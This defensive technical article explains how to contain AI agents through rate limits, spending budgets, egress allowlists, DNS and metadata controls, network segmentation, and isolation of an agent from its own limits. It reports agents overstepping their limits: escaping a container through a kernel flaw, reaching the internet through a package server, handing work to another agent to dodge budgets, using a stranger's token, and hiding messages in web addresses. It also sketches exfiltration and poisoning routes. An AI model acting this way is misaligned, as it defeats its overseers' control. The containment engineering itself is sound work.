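A rate limit caps how fast an agent can send traffic or make requests, and a budget caps the total it can use. An agent needs both because it could overload a service within seconds or slowly run up a large bill over a week. Linux control groups can limit an agent's memory and processor use, but they provide neither of these caps because they have no setting for network bandwidth.

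### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is a token bucket. This paragraph calls its tokens "credits" to avoid confusion with the text tokens that models process. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, part of a university networking textbook, defines the bucket by a fill rate and a capacity. Credits arrive at the fill rate, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. A packet of size S may pass only if the bucket holds at least S credits, and sending it removes S credits.

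Call the fill rate r and the capacity b. At the start of any period, the bucket holds at most b credits. Over the next t seconds, at most rt more arrive. The agent can't spend credits it doesn't have, so:

most traffic in time t = b + rt

An agent limited to 10 megabits a second, with a burst allowance of 50 megabits, can send at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 megabits in a minute. A 5-megabyte package is 40 megabits, so it fits within the burst allowance and passes at full speed. A 500-megabyte package takes more than six and a half minutes, which a developer will notice.

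The burst is short. According to Tor Project's *Network background*, a sender can use the full speed M of its connection for b / (M − r) seconds. If b is 50 megabits, r is 10 megabits a second and M is 1,000 megabits a second, the burst lasts 50/990, or about a twentieth, of a second.

Limiting each agent's traffic doesn't cap the fleet's total. If 200 agents each send 650 megabits in the same minute, together they average about 2.2 gigabits a second, more than twice what a 1-gigabit office connection can carry. After the first minute, they can keep sending 2 gigabits a second indefinitely. The company therefore needs a second bucket for the whole fleet, and every packet has to pass both. With a fleet rate of 500 megabits a second and a burst of 1,000 megabits, the fleet can send at most 31,000 megabits in a minute, however many agents it has.

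The fleet's bucket has to be at a point that all the traffic passes through. If the agents run on ten machines with no common gateway, the administrator can instead give each machine a tenth of the fleet's rate. This is simple but wasteful, because a busy machine can't use an idle machine's unused share.

### Where the bucket sits

The program that runs a microVM can limit the VM's network traffic from outside it. Cloud Hypervisor's *I/O Throttling* describes such a limiter, built on code from Firecracker. It can cap bytes per second and operations per second separately. It applies the same cap to sending and receiving independently, so a cap of 10 megabits a second allows 10 in each direction.

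The Linux kernel has its own token bucket, in its traffic control system. According to Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, it holds packets back even when the connection is free, to stay within the configured rate. At rates much above 1 megabit a second, it keeps to the rate on average but may send faster for a few milliseconds at a time. These bursts hardly matter for a bill or for most outside services. A plugin from CNI, a project that standardises container networking, sets up the same type of bucket for a container's incoming and outgoing traffic.

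Device and kernel limiters count bytes or packets, regardless of what a request is for. A proxy can count whole requests and keep a separate bucket for each agent, tool or destination, but it only limits traffic that goes through it. If an agent has another route out, the bucket on the network device is the only one that still applies. It makes sense to set a generous overall limit on the device and finer limits within it at the proxy.

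### Caps for each destination

An agent that stays within 10 megabits a second can still overload a small website, because the service in the earlier queueing example reaches its limit at about 8 megabits a second.

A cap for each destination should apply to the whole fleet, because the destination receives requests from all the agents. If each of 200 agents may send one request a second, a website could receive 200 a second. With a fleet-wide cap of five requests a second, the agents would raise the example service's load from 60 requests a second to up to 65, and its mean delay from 25 milliseconds to about 29. The company can set a low default cap like this for unfamiliar sites and a higher cap for its own package server, which it can expand if necessary.

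Traffic can also bunch up as it crosses a network. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that packets within a limit at one router may exceed it at another. A cap set just below what the destination can handle is therefore too high.

Counting requests is better than counting bytes, but it doesn't distinguish requests that need little processing from those that need a lot. An agent limited to 10 megabits a second in each direction can send 2,500 requests of 500 bytes every second, and just one of them can make a database search millions of records. If each search takes two seconds of processor time, one search a second keeps two processor cores busy.

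*Preventing Multimodal Cross-Domain Resource Abuse in MCP Tools* gives similar examples for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. An agent could search a dating site with an enormous radius or request extremely long videos. The radius is only a few digits in the request, so a limit on outgoing bytes would allow a 5,000 km search as well as a 5 km one.

A company can have its own tools refuse extreme values or deduct more credits for requests that use more resources. The token bucket allows variable deductions because S doesn't have to be a size in bytes. A lookup might take one credit and a full search 20.

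The company usually can't tell how much work a request creates for a stranger's server, so a limit on simultaneous requests works better there. If each answer takes two seconds, an agent allowed one open request at a time can make at most one request every two seconds. If the server slows down and takes ten seconds, the agent drops to one request every ten seconds. Wikimedia's limit of two simultaneous media downloads works this way. The method fails if the agent gives up early and tries again while the server is still working on the first request, so the proxy should keep counting an abandoned request toward the limit for a while.

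### Why long runs cost so much

A rate limit with burst size b and sustained rate r lets an agent send up to b + rt in time t, so the total keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. An agent limited to 10 megabits a second can transfer 108 gigabytes in a day. Only a limit on the total prevents this, which the Tor Project calls capping to distinguish it from throttling, or limiting the rate.

Model use needs such a cap even more. Because the runtime resends the whole conversation at every turn, the cost can grow faster than the length of the run. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the hundredth. For n turns that each add c tokens, the total is:

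input tokens = c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

For 100 turns, this comes to 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 200,000. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total because of the n² in the formula.

Caching reduces the cost because a provider can keep the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation and charge less when the runtime sends that part again. The table uses a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount on the part the model has already processed. It excludes charges for the model's output and any fee for storing the cache.

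| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 650,000 | $1.63 | $0.28 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $6.38 | $0.86 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $25.25 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $100.50 | $10.95 |

Even with caching, 200 turns cost 3.7 times as much as 100. Caches tend to expire after a pause, so if an agent waits an hour for a test suite, its next turn may cost the full price.

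Many runtimes shorten the conversation when it gets too long, usually by replacing older messages with a summary. If they never let it exceed W tokens, each turn uses at most W input tokens, and n turns use at most n × W. However, the agent may lose information it needs and repeat work.

### Limits on turns, calls, depth and tokens

The simplest budget is a maximum number of turns. Cutting it from 100 to 50 reduces the cost in the table by about three quarters, because later turns cost more than earlier ones. The limit is easy to enforce because the runtime only has to count the iterations of its own loop.

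One turn can contain several tool calls, so an agent limited to 50 turns might still make 500 calls. A separate limit on calls prevents this. PolicyLayer, a vendor whose proxy checks agents' tool calls, gives an example configuration that refuses further calls once a session reaches 500. It argues for setting the limit in the proxy because it then applies however the agent's own software is configured. That is a good reason, but the proxy only counts calls that pass through it. It also counts a shell command as one call, even if the command runs a script that sends 10,000 web requests, so restricting such a script requires limits on network traffic and running time.

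Recursion depth is the number of levels of sub-agents, or of follow-up tasks, below the original request. A depth limit doesn't restrict how many sub-agents or tasks can be started at each step, and in the earlier example, limits on both allowed 40 agents.

A shared budget is more reliable than a limit on how deep or wide the tree of sub-agents can grow. If the original agent starts with, say, 500 calls, every sub-agent draws on the same 500, so the total can't exceed 500 whether the calls are used in one long chain or a hundred short ones. But one stuck sub-agent can use up everyone's calls, so the runtime should also give each sub-agent a smaller limit of its own.

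The shared budget pool has to cover the whole project, not just the agents that officially belong to it. In the OpenAI incident, an agent running low on budget passed its research to another agent. Separate budgets can't prevent this kind of handover, but blocking the channel between the agents might.

Token limits can reduce waste within a single turn. Some models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for these as output. Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint warned, according to SC Media, that a short, harmless-looking prompt can make such a model reason for far longer than the question needs. A limit on turns or tool calls wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has taken only one turn and called no tools. A token limit on each response reduces the damage, provided reasoning tokens count toward it.

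The runtime also needs a rule for when a budget runs out. If it just stops the agent, it may leave behind a half-finished database change or a rented machine. It could instead stop ordinary work at 90% of the budget and keep the rest for saving notes and shutting things down. This clean-up has to work without the model, because the agent may ignore a request to clean up or use the remaining budget to continue its task.

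Limits can be much tighter for errors than for successful work. Churchill argues that an agent should stop and ask a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. A runtime could enforce this by ending a run after, say, five identical errors in a row. It shouldn't count repeated commands the same way, since Claude Code often ran the same test many times during normal work.

### OWASP's entry and Forcepoint's simulation

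Security specialists now treat missing budgets as a security flaw. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes one for applications built on language models. The current list, released in August (OWASP, 2026), draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. "Unbounded consumption", an application's lack of proper control over the resources it uses, rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth.

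The change of rank is weak evidence of how often this happens. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the vote and the incident data fully agreed on only one entry, which was not this one. The entry's content also changed, and now gives more attention to reasoning models and to cost asymmetry, where a request is cheap to send but expensive to answer. It also covers some matters that have little to do with runaway agents, such as copying a model by asking it an enormous number of questions.

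OWASP's description of rising costs, quoted by SC Media, is more useful. In it, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. At $2.50 per million tokens, that is 400 tokens on the first turn and 200,000 on the hundredth, which fits the growth in the table. A whole session would cost about $25. OWASP points out that many such sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars without any single request exceeding a rate limit.

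Forcepoint simulated another scenario from the OWASP list, agent-tool fan-out. A research agent looks up a topic, and a poisoned source returns a long list of "related" topics. The agent looks those up too, and each answer lists more. If every answer lists five new topics, the first lookup leads to 5 more, then 25, 125 and 625 at the following levels.

A simulated agent without limits made 500 tool calls and spent $10. A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, which stops the run when it detects too many follow-up tasks. It completed one call and spent $0.02.

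Forcepoint chose both numbers behind this difference. It capped the demonstration at 500 calls, which is why the first agent stopped there, and it assumed a price of $0.02 per call. With a cap of 5,000, the same simulation would have produced a bill of $100. Singh acknowledges this and adds that the real cost without a cap could be orders of magnitude higher. The lookup tool was also simulated, and Forcepoint, which sells security products, hasn't yet seen this scenario in practice.

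The protected agent stopped after one lookup, which saved money but probably left the question unanswered. A genuine encyclopedia article can also link to 50 related topics, so a circuit breaker strict enough to stop the poisoned run at once might stop a legitimate one. To measure this, Forcepoint would need to run both agents on ordinary research questions and count how many they still answered. The simulation also tested three controls together. The circuit breaker was probably the main reason the run stopped so early, since a call budget would have stopped it after one call only if the budget was one call.

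Still, the arithmetic behind the scenario is sound even without Forcepoint's figures. A tree that grows fivefold at each level soon exceeds any reasonable cost, and a total call budget limits the spending to a known amount. The budget works even if the source hasn't been identified as malicious, which is an advantage over the safety monitors that mostly missed the malicious tools in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

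### Checks before each call and alerts after the bill

Many companies rely on a billing alert, which sends a message when spending passes a threshold. Churchill argues that this can't control a fast agent, because by the time the alert arrives the money has gone. How much has gone depends on the rate of spending and the delay:

total spent = threshold + rate × (billing delay + reaction time)

Charges can appear long after the usage that caused them. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at OX Security, a security company, used up its monthly budget for the coding tool Cursor within hours, but the bills appeared hours or days later. Cloud billing alerts tend to lag too, because they depend on usage records that the provider collects and prices afterwards.

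Recent cases show how much money can be lost during such a delay. The accounting agent described earlier spent $50,000 in under an hour. Thieves with stolen keys can spend even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one who made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) relays a smaller case found by *The Register*, in which Rod Danan, who runs an interview-training company, was billed $10,138 after about 30 minutes. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker used a key belonging to METR for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits.

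| Case | Average spending per minute | Spending during a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | more than $830 | more than $50,000 |
| Stolen key, eight hours | about $2,100 | about $125,000 |
| Danan's stolen key | about $340 | about $20,000 |
| METR's stolen key | about $20 | about $1,200 |

With an eight-hour delay, the accounting agent could have spent $400,000 before anyone received an alert. A daily alert would have been enough in METR's case and might have limited the loss to about $29,000, or one day's worth of credits. But the credits may have been free to METR, and then an alert based on its bill might never have gone off. A budget should therefore count tokens and calls as well as dollars.

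A check before each call removes most of the delay. At the accounting agent's average rate, a budget of $100 would have stopped it after 30 calls, or about seven seconds.

To work reliably, the check has to reserve money before the call and correct the amount afterwards. The proxy knows how many tokens it is about to send and the maximum number the model may return, so it can calculate the highest possible price. For example, 150,000 input tokens at $2.50 per million cost $0.38, and a maximum of 16,000 output tokens at an assumed $10 per million adds $0.16. The proxy reserves $0.54, or refuses the call if less than that remains. When the response arrives, the proxy replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

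Without the reservation, calls made at the same time can together exceed the budget. Suppose $5 remains and an agent starts 50 calls that cost $1 each. If the proxy checks each call against the same $5, all 50 pass. With reservations, the first five use up the balance and the proxy refuses the other 45.

### What a check before each call misses

Some costs continue after the call that caused them. An agent can rent 20 cloud machines with 20 calls, and at $3 an hour each they cost $1,440 a day even if the agent does nothing else. The proxy can't reserve the full price, because nobody knows how long the machines will run. The company can set a quota on the number and size of machines and give each one an automatic shutdown time. If the agent may rent at most four machines for two hours each, they can cost at most $24.

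A proxy also can't stop a thief who has copied the key and calls the provider directly. For that, the company needs a cap on the key itself, set at the provider. Forcepoint recommends such hard caps for every key, according to SC Media.

The provider's rate limits may be far too high. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes before throttling took effect. That is more than 1,600 requests a second, far more than any ordinary development task would send.

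A provider's cap is not always as firm as it looks, either. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* also describes Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney who thought he had a $250 spending cap but woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars after his account was compromised. Google's systems had automatically moved him and Danan to higher billing tiers because of their account history, which raised their caps to as much as $100,000. Google refunded both after *The Register* reported on them. ITPro reports that Cursor's spending limits were off by default. An administrator should therefore test a cap by setting it to one dollar on a spare key and checking that calls fail once the dollar is spent.

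A hard spending cap can itself cause an outage, because everything that uses the key stops when the money runs out. Help Net Security describes another theft in which an attacker resold a company's access to AI models and drained its quotas. If a staging agent shares a key with the live shop, a loop in a test can use up the budget and switch off a feature that customers are using. Separate keys prevent this and make it possible to tell which agent spent the money.

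Budgets for individual agents add up, as their bandwidth does. If 200 agents may each spend $100 a day, the company could be charged up to $20,000 a day. A fleet budget of $2,000 a day would still let up to 20 agents spend their full $100 on the same day.

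## How is an agent kept from reaching machines it has no need to reach?

The most reliable way is default-deny egress, in which the network blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. But a service on the allowlist may have its own internet access, and an agent that gets that service to fetch things for it can reach far more than the listed destinations.

### A network policy for the checkout task

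An administrator writing a network policy for the agent that has to fix the shop's failing checkout test would first block all outbound traffic. In Anthropic's deployment guide, the agent's container has no outside network interface, so every direct connection to another machine fails. On a cloud server, the administrator can put the containers on a private network with no route to the internet.

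The second step is to list what the task needs.

| Destination | What the task needs from it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | The missing library | Downloads only, during set-up |
| Code host | The project's code | One repository, during set-up |
| Staging database | Test orders | One address and port |
| Payment simulator | Test payments | One name and port |
| Model provider | The model's responses | One name, if the runtime is inside the sandbox |

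The cloud provider's control plane isn't on the list, because a set-up script can start the database before the agent begins.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* notes that finding the right entries can take trial and error. The administrator can run the test in the closed sandbox, see which connections fail, add the justified ones and run it again. This may take several rounds, because a program often stops at its first failed connection. A person has to judge each entry, since programs also try to contact machines they don't need. For example, if an old settings file points to the live database, the failed connections will include that database, and the administrator should correct the file instead of adding the address.

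The third step is to permit only those destinations. The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. On Docker's hosted platform, an entry for `example.com` covers only that name, while on GitHub it also covers every subdomain. A team that copies its list from Docker to GitHub therefore permits more than it meant to. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on that host.

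Fourth, the administrator routes the permitted web traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Programs usually get the proxy's address from environment variables, settings that a program inherits when it starts, but some programs ignore them. According to Anthropic, the built-in web request function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. Such a program would bypass the proxy if the sandbox still had a direct route out. The sandbox has none, so the connection fails, and a developer has to turn on proxy support before a Node.js test can reach the payment simulator.

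Most database drivers ignore the proxy too, so the staging database needs a separate rule. In Docker's *Local policy*, this rule specifies an IP address and a port. Anthropic's documentation says that a database driver can't connect from inside Claude Code's own sandbox, even to a permitted host. It suggests running the command outside the sandbox, where no network limits apply. For the checkout test, it would be safer to run all of Claude Code in a container, with a firewall that permits the one database address.

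The last step is to log every decision to allow or deny a connection, with the time, the agent and the destination. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can export a record of each connection that its proxy allows or denies. Docker advises users to test their setup by attempting a connection from inside the sandbox and then checking the logged decision. The administrator should test at least one destination that the agent must be able to reach and one that it must not, such as the live database.

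### Filtering by address, name and request method

A firewall that filters by address checks each connection's destination IP address and port against a list of allowed destinations. This works for every kind of program, including database drivers, and doesn't require the program's cooperation. But many websites share addresses on the same content delivery network, so a rule that allows a public package registry could also admit thousands of unrelated sites. The registry's addresses can also change without notice, and the rule could then block it. Address rules are better suited to internal machines, whose addresses the company controls.

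A proxy can filter by domain name. Since most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually check only the name the program supplies when it requests a connection. Anthropic and Docker warn about domain fronting, in which a program supplies a permitted name but reaches another site hosted by the same provider.

A rule that allows a domain name allows everything behind it. A rule for GitHub, for example, permits every user's projects there. The standard list of allowed domains in Docker's local sandbox contains a wildcard for Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, which covers every customer's storage because each customer has a separate subdomain. An agent with a suitable credential could therefore upload the company's files to a stranger's account.

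Some filters check more than the domain name. GitHub's accepts a web address with a path, which can limit an agent to one project on a package server. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can restrict requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. A request's method indicates its type. GET normally retrieves data and POST normally submits it, so this setting would stop most orders, uploads and form submissions.

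A GET request can still send data out, because its address can contain text. In an example OpenAI based on its training records, an agent writes an answer and a question for other agents into the path of a web address. A read-only rule can also break legitimate work, since Git uses POST even to download code over the web. The checkout test would need an exception because it has to send payments to the simulator with POST.

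A proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to check its path or method, then encrypt it again before forwarding it. Programs accept this only if the administrator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. The proxy can then read passwords and customer data in the traffic, so it needs at least as much protection as the systems behind it.

### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a machine by name, it normally gets the machine's IP address from a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver. A program can use these lookups to send data out by putting a piece of a file in an invented name under a domain, because the lookup can travel to the server responsible for that domain. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but permits any DNS lookup can therefore still leak data slowly.

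NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This is only a partial solution, because a trusted resolver that forwards every query still passes on any data encoded in it. The resolver should also refuse names that the policy doesn't permit, as the one in Docker's local sandbox apparently does. Lookups fail inside Anthropic's isolated container, and the proxy resolves only permitted names.

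Whoever controls a domain can also make its name point to any address, including one inside the company. A proxy that checks only the name would then connect the agent to an internal machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's optional network proxy refuses a name that resolves to a private or local address, even if the name is on the allowlist. It also warns that this check can't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which the name's address changes between the check and the connection. To prevent that, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI therefore advises users who face hostile DNS to enforce limits at a lower layer too.

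Anthropic's proxy is less strict. It blocks a name that resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain special addresses, but allows a name on the allowlist that resolves to an ordinary private address on the company's network. The payment simulator would work in Claude Code as soon as its name is on the list, while Codex would also need a rule for its exact address. Codex's behaviour is safer, but the extra rule may annoy people into turning on Codex's broader setting, which opens all private addresses.

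### Cloud metadata addresses

One of those special addresses should have its own rule. Cloud providers run a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, where a virtual machine can look up information about itself. If the machine has a cloud role, programs on it can often get temporary credentials for that role there. An agent on the staging server might then be able to start cloud machines, even though it was given no cloud key for its task.

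This request doesn't reach a firewall at the edge of the company's network, because the cloud host answers it locally, so the administrator has to block the address at the sandbox or on the server. Giving the server no cloud role also helps, if the task doesn't need one.

GitHub's recommended allowlist for its coding agent includes 168.63.129.16, which it labels as Azure's metadata service. Despite that label, the entry probably isn't a security hole, because Azure machines use the address mainly for name lookups and communication with the host, and get role credentials from 169.254.169.254. But a company that copies the list to its own Azure servers should check whether its agents need this entry.

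### Dividing the internal network

Blocking an agent's internet access doesn't stop it from reaching the company's own machines. Internal segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it. Without segmentation, the checkout agent could still send test orders to the real warehouse system, even with no internet access.

The administrator can put the sandboxes in their own network segment and let them connect only to the internal destinations listed in the policy. If a test running in a sandbox reads the live database's address from an old file, its connection fails. This works only if the staging and live databases have different addresses or ports. If they share both, network rules can't separate them, and the permissions on the agent's database account have to block access to the live data.

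Agents also need to be separated from each other. Docker blocks direct traffic between local sandboxes, and its policy settings can't change that. But two agents can exchange messages through any service that both can write to, as OpenAI's agents did on their package server. A mirror that agents can download from but not upload to removes the simplest way to do this.

### Network access during set-up only

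Many coding tasks need the internet only to install software. Codex's cloud version therefore installs packages with a set-up script that has full internet access. The agent starts after the script finishes, and by default it has no internet access. A person can read the script beforehand but can't know in advance which commands the agent will run.

The separation has some gaps. A malicious package can run code during set-up, when it can contact any server. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover processes started by set-up steps, so if one of those steps starts a local service that fetches web pages on request, and the service keeps running, the agent may be able to reach the web through it later. If the set-up script is in the project directory, the agent can also edit it and have its additions run with internet access next time. Someone should review changes to that script before it runs again.

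Turning the network off after set-up is also less convenient. If the checkout agent discovers halfway through its work that a library is missing, it has to report this, and a person or an automatic check then adds the library to the set-up script and starts a new run. For a common library this wastes time, so a mirror that stays available while the agent works is often a reasonable compromise.

### Defaults in current products

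The defaults matter because many teams never change them. They also change quickly, so the table gives the date of each company's documentation.

| Product | Documentation date | What the agent's commands can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes, local | 25 November 2026 | Only destinations that a rule permits |
| Docker Sandboxes, hosted | 21 November 2026 | Any host |
| Claude Code, local (Anthropic) | 21 October 2026 | Anything the user's machine can reach, because the sandbox is off |
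| Claude Code, cloud (Anthropic) | 28 July 2026 | Package registries and other listed domains |
| Codex, local (OpenAI) | 7 June 2026 | Nothing |
| Codex, cloud (OpenAI) | 9 May 2026 | Nothing after set-up |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | 25 August 2026 | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list |

A Chinese edition of the Codex cloud page, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, confirmed the same default on 3 September.

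Users of Docker's local product choose one of three network presets before the first run. Open permits all connections. Balanced permits connections to model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Locked Down blocks everything, including the model provider. Docker's hosted product applies Open to every sandbox unless someone changes the account setting. The hosted product combines the permissions of all selected policies, so adding Balanced to Open doesn't restrict anything. A team that moves its agents from laptops to the hosted service could lose its network limits without noticing.

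When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the list of permitted domains is empty, and in its ordinary permission mode Claude Code asks the user about each new host. But if a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. An administrator who relies on the sandbox should change this default so that Claude Code exits instead.

In Codex, turning on network access for local commands gives them unrestricted access unless the separate proxy feature is also on, and the proxy is off by default. A user who only wants to install one package can therefore go from no access to full access by changing one setting. Codex's web search is safer than it sounds because, by default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages.

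Ready-made lists of allowed domains are broad. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies contains 71 domains, including google.com, microsoft.com and several code hosts, though a Python project may need only two of them to install its packages. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how a company can set one list for all its projects, but by default the choice is left to each project, and its administrators can add their own entries.

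Several of these limits cover only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't follow the sandbox's domain list, and local tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol run with the user's full access. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover these servers either. If the checkout agent has a browser connected in this way, the browser may be able to open a customer's website that the shell can't reach. NVIDIA recommends putting all of an agent's tools and helper programs inside the sandbox. A firewall around the whole machine is a useful backup because it also covers programs that the agent's maker left out.

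### When a permitted service can reach the internet

The number of entries on an allowlist is a poor measure of how far an agent can reach. If the checkout agent can contact only a package mirror, but the mirror can contact any website, an agent that takes over the mirror can contact any website too. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it and overlook what the destination can reach. Agents at OpenAI that had no direct internet access got out in this way, through a package server they were allowed to use.

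An agent can sometimes reach other machines through a permitted service without taking it over. A payment simulator may send a confirmation to whatever address the caller supplies. A code host may start a build machine with open internet access whenever someone uploads a change. Anthropic warns operators to make sure that an agent with broad credentials for a permitted domain can't use that domain to trigger other network requests. To find these routes, an administrator can list everything each permitted service can contact, then do the same for those destinations until nothing new turns up.

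GitLab suggests that package servers refuse agents' requests to administrative functions, since agents only need to download files. It also suggests allowing the servers to contact only the registries they copy from. GitLab advises companies to monitor these servers and to protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as they would protect a service exposed to the internet.

Limiting the server's own connections is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it still helps after an agent has found an unknown flaw and taken control. Some risk remains because public registries also accept uploads. Allowing the server only to download reduces this risk, provided that a separate machine the agent doesn't control enforces the limit. The strictest option is a mirror with no internet connection, but then every new library has to wait for staff to approve it and copy it over.

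OpenAI's August 2026 report describes similar changes. The company is limiting outgoing access from its research clusters to approved destinations. It is also closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. Some may use a service that provides cached web content if their work requires it. Other research workloads may also use this service, and OpenAI approves live fetching for them case by case. That caution makes sense because a cache that fetches live pages on request is another permitted service with internet access.

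High-risk workloads also get two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. The incident provides some evidence for this design. One agent gained root access on the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outer controls still blocked it from reaching the internet until it went through the package server.

Two layers don't help much if they share an exception. Suppose each layer fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if both layers permit the same package server, a flaw in that server gets the agent past both. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach. The report describes much of this work as still under way and gives no test results, so it's too early to say how well the changes would contain the models that got out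 before.

### Do strict lists push agents to other routes?

A strict allowlist can break a task, and an agent that can't finish may look for a way around the list. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. This is a good reason to prepare tasks properly but a weak one for open egress. The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's login token to look for a protein file already had web access, which gave it more places to search.

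A local mirror is the simplest remedy, because an agent that can get its packages has less reason to look elsewhere. The mirror should hold the versions the project uses and any test data the task refers to.

The agent should also be told clearly when a connection is blocked. If the network silently drops the connection, the agent sees a timeout and may retry, change the network settings or rewrite working code. Anthropic's sandbox names the blocked host in the command's result. GitHub puts the blocked address and the command responsible in a warning on the pull request, the page where people review the agent's changes, so the warning mostly helps the reviewer. A good message would also say that the block is deliberate and explain how to ask for access. Some of OpenAI's agents continued after recognising that their actions were out of bounds, so the block has to hold even if the agent ignores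 the message.

The product shouldn't give the agent an easy way around a block. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may request to run it again outside the sandbox. A person or a classifier usually reviews the request, but the command runs without a prompt in the mode that skips permission checks, or if an existing rule allows that type of command. A company can turn these retries off, and probably should for unattended agents.

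Agents still need a legitimate way to request access. NVIDIA recommends that a person approve each exception every time the agent requests it, and that the company keep a list of forbidden destinations that no user can override. Asking each time makes sense for rare, risky requests. A reviewed, permanent rule is safer for a package registry that the agent contacts all day, because people soon stop reading frequent prompts.

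Claude Code's auto mode lets commands reach extra hosts without permanent exceptions or constant prompts. The model lists the extra hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and any approval lasts only while that command runs. Because the classifier can make mistakes, a company can also lock the list of allowed hosts and refuse all such additions.

Some tasks can't be done under any acceptable policy. If the checkout test passes only when it contacts a partner's live system, a message or mirror won't help, and the team should replace the partner's system with a simulator or withdraw the task. A person can catch many of these cases by running the task's set-up and main commands inside the sandbox before assigning the task. The instructions should also let the agent finish by reporting what blocked it. In training, the agent must receive some credit for that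 report when the task really is impossible.

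## How is a privileged agent prevented from changing its own limits?

A limit on a privileged agent holds only if the agent's privileges don't let it tamper with whatever enforces the limit. An agent with root on a server, for example, can edit a memory cap set on that server. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the supervisor, the software that checks an agent's requests, holds its credentials and keeps the log. They argue that the supervisor's controls are only as strong as its isolation from the agent.

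Widely used agents break this rule. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as their input processing, so code that took over the input processing could also bypass the checks.

The rule must also cover credentials and the cloud account, because a memory cap on one machine doesn't stop an agent with a cloud key from renting others.

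### Root in a container, in a microVM and on the host

| Where the agent has root | What it can change | What it can't change without a further flaw or credential |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | Control groups, firewall, proxy and logs on that machine | Limits in the surrounding network and the cloud account |
| In an ordinary container | Files and programs in the container | Control groups and firewall on the host |
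| In a microVM | Everything its own kernel enforces, including control groups and a firewall | The VM's memory and processors, and the proxy on the host |

Whether a container stops an agent with root from changing its own limits depends on the configuration. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and Docker withholds several of them from an ordinary container, including the one for reconfiguring the network. Root in such a container can install packages but normally can't raise its own memory cap. Starting the container in privileged mode removes this protection by restoring the missing capabilities. Giving the container access to the host's Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers, also removes it, because whoever controls the daemon effectively has root on the host. A firewall inside the container is weak too, because setting it up there requires the network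 capability, and an agent with root and that capability can delete the rules.

The sample container in Anthropic's deployment guide is stricter. It removes every capability, runs the agent as an ordinary user and stops programs from gaining privileges, which disables `sudo`. The checkout agent couldn't install its missing system library in this container. Anthropic also suggests mapping root in the container to an unprivileged user on the host, which limits the damage if a process escapes.

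Processes in an ordinary container still call the host's kernel directly. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container on the package server and gain root on the host, from which they could reach connected systems. OpenAI then required a microVM for every workload in that research environment.

In a microVM, the agent can safely have root if the host enforces the important limits. If the host gives the VM two processors and 8 GB of memory, the agent can't exceed that even by deleting every control-group limit inside the VM. Control groups inside the VM can still stop a test from crashing the agent's runtime, but they don't protect against an agent that tries to remove them.

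MicroVMs can also have flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from virtual machines. Anthropic says a VM isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the software that runs it and emulates its hardware.

### What the stronger boundary costs

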